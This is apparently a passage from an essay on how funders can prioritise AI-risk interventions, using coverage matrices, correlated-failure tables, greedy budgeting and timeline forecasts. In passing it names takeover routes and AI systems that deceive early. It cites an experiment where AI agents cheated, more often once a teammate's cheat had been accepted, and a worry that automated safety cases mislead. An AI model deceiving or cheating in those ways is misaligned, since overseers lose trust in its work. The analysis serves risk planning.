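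A layer that fails to stop an attacker may still slow them down or raise an alarm. If each of five layers has an independent 20% chance of detecting an attacker who gets through all of them, the chance of at least one warning is 67%. A planner who scores only the attacks a layer stops would miss this benefit. But an expert attacker may know how to avoid the alarms too, and a warning is useful only if someone can still act on it.

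Vaid's experiments show how much timing can matter. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when a teammate's cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the teammate's cheat.

Planners therefore still need to ask whether defenses could fail together, but the adversary objection changes the question. For route A, they should ask whether one capable opponent could defeat all the layers in the same attempt, and how much time and secrecy the opponent would lose in defeating each one. Accidental failures still matter, because an opponent has an easier job if a software update has just disabled three of the monitors.

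### Adding a second table

A coverage matrix has no place to record the conditions that would make several defenses fail together, so the planner needs a second table, with defenses on one axis and failure conditions on the other. *A Cause-Defense Approach to the Understanding and Analysis of Common Cause Failures* (Mitchell, 1990) describes a related tool from nuclear engineering, tables that match the causes of shared failures with a plant's defenses against them.

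Dung and Mai's seven conditions are a good start for technical defenses. To find others, the planner can look for what the defenses have in common. For industrial equipment, Rausand and Lundteigen's examples include the same design, software, staff, procedures and location. For AI defenses, the equivalents might be the same underlying model, training data, company or government.

Here is a small version for route A in the running example. The entries are judgments made up for practice.

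| Defense | Systems deceive early | Capabilities jump suddenly | Governments stop enforcing AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Biodefense | Holds | May fail | Holds |
| Slowing the race | Holds | May fail | May fail |

As in the coverage matrix, each entry needs a written reason, and the planner should check that the reason supports the entry. For example, biodefense may fail after a jump in AI capabilities because a much more capable system might design pathogens faster than laboratories can respond. Slowing the race may fail because the jump comes before anyone has agreed to slow down.

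Next, the planner reads down the columns. A sudden jump may defeat all three defenses, which the coverage matrix doesn't show. The planner then checks the columns in pairs. If systems deceive early and governments stop enforcing the rules, only biodefense is left, and it has the lowest score in the row.

The last step is to score any new defense on the cases where the existing ones fail. In the earlier example with a 50% β, a layer that stops 80% of attacks on its own cuts the remaining risk by 45% as the second layer of its kind, but by only 8% as the third. Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favor techniques that fail differently, even over more reliable ones. In the same example, adding a second, similar layer that fails 20% of the time leaves an 11% chance that both fail, while adding an independent layer that fails 40% of the time leaves an 8% chance.

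Comparing defenses two at a time isn't enough. Three defenses might each fail 20% of the time, and each pair might fail together 4% of the time, as they would if they were independent. All three could still fail together in as many as 4% of cases, rather than the 0.8% expected if all three were independent. The planner should ask how often a new defense would work when every defense already in the row has failed.

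The answer can reverse the ranking of two new defenses. Suppose half of the takeovers in route A would follow a sudden jump, and the three existing defenses stop none of those. If their average scores stay the same, they must be twice as effective against the other half, and the remaining risk is about 3.6% instead of 3.0%. A planner must then choose between a new defense that stops 20% of takeovers, but none that follow a jump, and one that stops only 10% of takeovers, all of which follow a jump.

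| New defense | Coverage score | Gain in the coverage matrix | Gain after allowing for jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works only without a jump | 20% | 0.60 points | 0.23 points |
| Works only after a jump | 10% | 0.30 points | 0.60 points |

The second defense has half the coverage score and reduces the risk by more than twice as much.

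## Turning the table into a budget

A planner with a weighted table can try to give every route some protection or to reduce the total remaining risk as much as possible. These aims lead to different budgets. Suppose the four interventions in the running example cost the same and there is money for three. To cut the risk from every route by at least 20%, the planner has to buy biodefense for route B, legal checks for route C, and slowing the race for route D, which also meets the target for route A. This lowers the summed risk of the four routes from 12% to 7.55%. Replacing legal checks with alignment research lowers it to 6.97%, but cuts the risk from route C by only 10%.

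Insisting on coverage therefore gives up 0.58 percentage points. In return, the planner gets some protection against being wrong about route C, because legal checks would be the better third purchase if C's probability were above about 3.6% instead of 2%. Hardly anyone can estimate that probability precisely enough to distinguish 2% from 3.6%, so the trade is reasonable.

The first aim also depends on what counts as protection. If any reduction in risk counts, slowing the race covers all four rows, and the planner could fund only that.

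### Buying the best next item

The usual method for the second aim is to buy whichever intervention reduces the total most, recalculate every row, and repeat until the money runs out. The table shows each intervention's gain in percentage points at each step.

| Step | Alignment research | Biodefense | Legal checks | Slowing the race | Purchase | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 2.10 | 0.80 | 1.90 | Biodefense | 9.90% |
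| 2 | 1.62 | – | 0.80 | 1.63 | Slowing the race | 8.27% |
| 3 | 1.30 | – | 0.72 | – | Alignment research | 6.97% |
| 4 | – | – | 0.72 | – | Legal checks | 6.25% |

The recalculation lowers the value of alignment research from 1.80 points at the start to 1.30 by the third step, because the first two purchases have already prevented some of the takeovers it would have stopped.

The second step is nearly a tie, so a planner should spend less time on it than on the first. Biodefense comes first only because of its 10% score against takeover by misaligned AI, and that score is doubtful, since many takeovers might not need a pathogen. If that score is really zero, biodefense's first gain falls to 1.5 points, and slowing the race comes first, alignment research second and biodefense third. The order changes once the score drops below about 7%, so the planner should check that cell before the other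 fifteen. A planner with money for three interventions would buy the same three either way.

The method has a guarantee, dating from 1978, that applies when an extra purchase never does harm and adds less the more the planner has already bought. Suppose the planner can make k purchases. Adding the best possible set of k items would close the whole gap between the current result and the best one, so at least one of those items must close at least a kth of it. The method always picks an item at least that good, so each purchase leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the remaining gap. After k purchases, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap is left, which is 25% for two purchases, 30% for three and about 37% for a large number.

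The method therefore always achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction. *Submodular Maximization under Supermodular Constraint* (Srivastava and Teng, 2026) notes that no efficient method can guarantee more for every problem of this kind unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

The 63% is a worst case. In the running example, the method finds the best set for every budget. With 30 interventions and money for ten, it needs 255 calculations, while checking every combination would take about 30 million. A computer could manage that, but a committee can argue about ten purchases one at a time. (The guarantee is only about the numbers in the table, and it doesn't help if the scores are wrong.)

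### When buying one item at a time fails

The first problem is that costs are unequal, so buying whatever gains the most per dollar can go badly wrong. Suppose a planner has $10 million. A small project costs $1 million and gains 0.2 points, and a large one costs $10 million and gains 1.5. The small project gains more per dollar, so the planner buys it and can no longer afford the large one. A more careful method tries every small set of opening purchases, spends the rest of the budget in each case by gain per dollar, and keeps the best result. According to Srivastava and Teng, an augmented method of this kind restores the 63% guarantee.

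Interventions that depend on each other are harder to budget for. For example, one project might build a test that detects whether a model could help someone engineer a pandemic. Suppose that models a good test could catch account for half of route B's 3%, or 1.5 points, and that this test catches 80% of them. If a regulator blocked every model the test caught, the gain would be 1.2 points. But regulators may ignore a bad result, and a second project could pay for the lawyers and staff to act on it.

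| | No test | Test in place |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator acts 25% of the time | 0 | 0.30 points |
| Regulator acts 75% of the time | 0 | 0.90 points |

Now suppose the planner can afford two of four equally priced projects: the test, the enforcement project, and two unrelated projects that gain 0.35 points each. On its own, the test gains 0.30 points and the enforcement project gains nothing. A planner using the step-by-step method therefore buys the two unrelated projects and gains 0.70 points, although the test and the enforcement project together would have gained 0.90.

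Bai and Bilmes (2018) prove in *Greed is Still Good* that when items can be worth more together, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed share of the best result in general (again, unless P = NP). They recover a guarantee that depends on how an item's worth alone compares with what it adds once everything else is in place. If the items only strengthen one another, and each is worth alone at least half of what it adds last, the step-by-step method gets at least half of the best total. The enforcement project is worth nothing alone, so here the guarantee is zero. Combining the pair into a single column, as suggested earlier, solves this. The column costs twice as much as one project, but it gains 0.45 points per project and beats the alternatives.

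One funder has paid for both halves of a pair like this. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes three grants, worth about $760,000, for evaluating AI models and making the results comparable. It also describes two grants, worth about $400,000, to defend Britain's AI safety institutions politically and to coordinate organizations in the field. Founders Pledge funded both because, it says, evaluation capacity "is worthless if the institutions that use it get dismantled".

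Some interventions also do harm. Suppose alignment research made AI systems so obedient that route C, a seizure of power by a small group, became a fifth more likely. The first gain from alignment research would then fall from 1.80 to 1.40 points. The planner can still subtract the harm and buy the best next item, but the 1978 guarantee no longer applies.

### Costs that change quickly

A coverage matrix has no column for cost, yet a small change in cost can matter as much as a change in a score. In the running example, alignment research would move from third to first if its cost fell by about 15%.

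Parts of alignment research may already be much cheaper than that. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten problems, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, and tried them on small open models for about 30 minutes each. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

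Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one researcher spending the allowed eight hours on one idea.

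The comparison favors the agents in two ways. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The $4 also leaves out the cost of training the models. In an earlier automated project, Anthropic spent about $18,000 on 800 hours of agent research, including training. That is $22 an hour, still about a seventh of the human wage.

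A planner shouldn't cut the price of the whole column, though, because Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to problems that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and they didn't test whether the improvements survive a lot of further training on other tasks. If half the work became ten times cheaper and the rest stayed the same, the column's price would fall by 45%. In the running example, that is enough to put alignment research first, provided the cheap half is as useful as the expensive half.

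The dangerous failures in a takeover could be ones nobody has a benchmark for. Fixing one problem can also worsen another, so when Chen and colleagues moved to a commercial model, they had their agents work on all ten problems at once and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. They started from an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released.

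*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a more serious worry. It argues that handing alignment research to AI agents could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases (the arguments developers use to show that a system is safe), even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. If that is right, cheap automated research could make takeover more likely by leading a company to release a system it should have kept back. A planner who takes this seriously should split the column into "AI agents fix measured failures", which can have a low price and a modest score, and "AI agents judge whether a system is safe", which might deserve a negative score.

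People can be scarcer than money. If ten new projects all recruit from the same few hundred specialists, each makes the others more expensive, so together they cost more than the sum of their separate costs. Srivastava and Teng show that if costs grow with the square of the number of projects, they can guarantee only 28% of the best total, and the method might spend up to four times the budget to reach it. It may do much better in practice. When they simulated choosing AI agents for a debate, the method matched the best possible set on the smaller problems.

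### Interventions that arrive too late

A law that takes three years to pass can't prevent a catastrophe next year. The planner therefore needs to estimate how much of the danger will still lie ahead when each intervention starts to work.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

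Suppose one project takes six months to start working and would gain 1 point if it were in place today, while another takes three years and would gain 2. If the forecast is right, perhaps 90% of the danger will still lie ahead after six months, but only 30% after three years. If progress is slower, the figures might be 98% and 80%.

| Project | Gain if it worked today | Gain if the forecast is right | Gain if progress is slower |
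|---|---|---|---|
| Ready in six months | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Ready in three years | 2.0 | 0.60 | 1.60 |

With these invented figures, the slow project is better unless the planner thinks the fast forecast is more than about 67% likely to be right. Many people who find the forecast plausible would give it a lower probability than that, so short timelines don't automatically rule out slow work. A catastrophe may also come at a different time from the date when AI replaces researchers, and the timing may vary by route. A gradual loss of human influence could take years after that date, which leaves more time for a slow project on route D than for one on route A.

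Slowing the race also gives every other project more time. If a slowdown raised the share of danger still ahead in three years from 30% to 50%, the slow project would gain 1.0 points instead of 0.6. The extra 0.4 points come from combining the two interventions, so a planner who scores them separately will miss them. Lifland and colleagues conclude that pausing frontier AI development, or at least pacing it, is urgent.

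### How funders say they choose

The funders below explain their priorities publicly, but none of these explanations includes a coverage matrix or mentions using one.

In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba says the OpenAI Foundation began with engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, model safety and AI's effects on young people because these areas "sit at the intersection of large, near-term risks and immediate impact". This reasoning is close to the second aim but gives more weight to speed. In biology, the Foundation favors defenses that work against any pathogen, and in cybersecurity it favors organizations that can't afford good protection. Routes A and B from the running example fit clearly into the list, but route C, a seizure of power, has no obvious place in it. Part of route D may fall under the Foundation's separate program on jobs and the economy. Zaremba says the Foundation will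 add other areas, and a planner could ask whether route C will be one of them.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) groups the funder's work into three pillars, which are making AI capabilities and risks more visible, developing technical and policy safeguards, and training people and building institutions. Each pillar is a group of columns because it could help against any route. The funder does compare marginal value, saying it can usually recommend grants to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety grants its main donor, Good Ventures, would make. One reason is that Good Ventures passes over some strong opportunities, such as certain conservative policy groups.

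Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* says that most money and attention go to preventing the release of dangerous AI, and that fewer funders prepare for what happens afterward. Its suggestions include ways to shut down a dangerous system quickly, training officials to resist manipulation and blackmail, and keeping AI out of nuclear command. It gives four reasons to fund such work: it adds another layer of defense, helps against several threats, has few funders, and is probably easier than prevention. Much of the argument depends on the last reason, because a neglected layer is worth funding only if the next dollar does a lot there. Founders Pledge expects prevention to get harder as companies and states race, which is plausible, but it doesn't estimate how much a resilience grant lowers the risk. Its own grant was $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a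 Washington think tank, to study how the US government could detect and respond to AI threats.

The figures below, from a summer edition of the 2026 bulletin of AI safety funders, show how much money depends on methods like these.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Staff | Giving per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 70 | $14 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350 million | 13 | $27 million |
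| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 2 | $125 million |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | 8 | $13 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | 8 | $4 million |

The amounts are rough, and Longview's, for instance, comes from doubling its growth in the first half of the year. The bulletin's table compares funders by money, number of grants, staff and open calls, and has no column for routes. Staff numbers matter because someone has to judge each grant. Two people responsible for $250 million will probably make a few large grants or rely on outside advisers, and either way they won't have much time to score hundreds of cells.

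### Spread the money or concentrate it?

A small donor should usually concentrate their giving. A donor with $1 million controls less than a tenth of a percent of this year's money and can't use up the good opportunities in any cell. If one project is the best buy for the first $100,000, it's probably still the best buy for the last $100,000. Splitting the money ten ways would also require the donor to learn about ten subjects.

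Large funders are in a different position because each grant they make lowers the value of the next. Suppose a second unit of each intervention in the running example cuts risk by half as much as the first. After buying one unit of each, the planner would gain 0.50 points from a second unit of slowing the race, 0.49 from biodefense and 0.45 from alignment research. Because these gains are so close, the planner can spread the next round of money across all three with almost no loss, which protects against a mistake in any one score.

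Spreading money across worldviews can also help fund work that a single table leaves out. Someone who sees AI risk as a technical problem, someone who sees it as a problem of political power, and someone who distrusts both of their models would choose different columns as well as enter different probabilities. A funder who maximizes expected gain from one table will never fund an intervention it omits, and tables tend to omit work that is hard to describe in advance. When money is plentiful, failing to fund something good may be a bigger danger than funding something useless. A funder could set aside part of the budget for small grants to unscored projects and review the results after six to twelve months.

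But people can use this argument to excuse almost any grant. A project isn't valuable just because existing methods can't evaluate it, and at some point its supporters should be able to describe what success would look like.

Dividing a budget between worldviews can also miss good compromises. In the earlier example with three sets of probabilities, the project on route C came second for everyone. If each person controlled a third of the money and funded their favorite project, two would choose the one on A, one would choose the one on D, and nobody would fund C. People who divide a budget this way should compare their second choices before spending.

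Having several independent funders gives some of the same protection. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to act on its view that AI progress was making technical safety work more valuable. It says it's glad that a separate fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already making grants for that work.

### Keeping the table current

Annual reviews are too infrequent at the moment. On August 16, 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. By November 10 those forecasts had moved sharply, mainly because of an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic was making progress. Under even the most aggressive of their August models, the speedup they now infer had less than a 4% chance of happening. A planner who rescored the table every January would have spent the autumn with the wrong weights on slow projects.

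Rescoring everything each month would also waste time. It's better to use the break-even values to write a trigger next to each important cell. For biodefense and route A in the running example, the trigger is any evidence that could push the score below 7%. The near-tie between slowing the race and alignment research needs no trigger, because the wrong choice would be only 0.01 points worse.

New money is another reason to update the table. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced on September 3, 2026, commits $1 billion to help essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks. The money comes from the company and is separate from the OpenAI Foundation's grants. A planner should record that much more work is under way in cyberdefense and ask what the next grant would add. The planner should not enter the whole sum as cash, because part of it is subsidized access to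 OpenAI's own products. The coverage score should change only when there is some sign that the defenses work.

Losses should trigger a review as well. Founders Pledge warns that political support for Britain's AI Security Institute has weakened and that what took years to build could disappear quickly. If the institute closed, its column would change, and so would the score of every project that relies on its tests.

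When several funders use the same table, they may all fund the same intervention. Suppose three funders can each afford one unit in the running example, and each independently picks biodefense. If the second unit is half as effective as the first and the third a quarter as effective, together they gain about 3.0 points. If they instead took turns and recalculated after each purchase, they would fund biodefense, slowing the race, and alignment research, and gain 5.0 points.

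Funders can coordinate without a central authority. Each can enter its planned grants in a shared table, with amounts and dates, so that the next funder to decide sees an updated row. A funder can also promise to pay for a project if nobody else has by a certain day, so that they don't all wait for one another. Some of this work needs paid staff. Founders Pledge gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that runs coordination groups for about 130 organizations, after dozens of groups had each worked out their own response to the release of a new Anthropic model.

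However, two funders sometimes have good reason to support the same cell. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source, and that a group working on European policy benefits from recognizably European donors. For such groups, a dollar from a second funder can allow Good Ventures to give about one dollar more. A shared table should therefore record how much of its budget each project wants from one donor, so that a second funder doesn't pass over a cell just because it already lists a funder.
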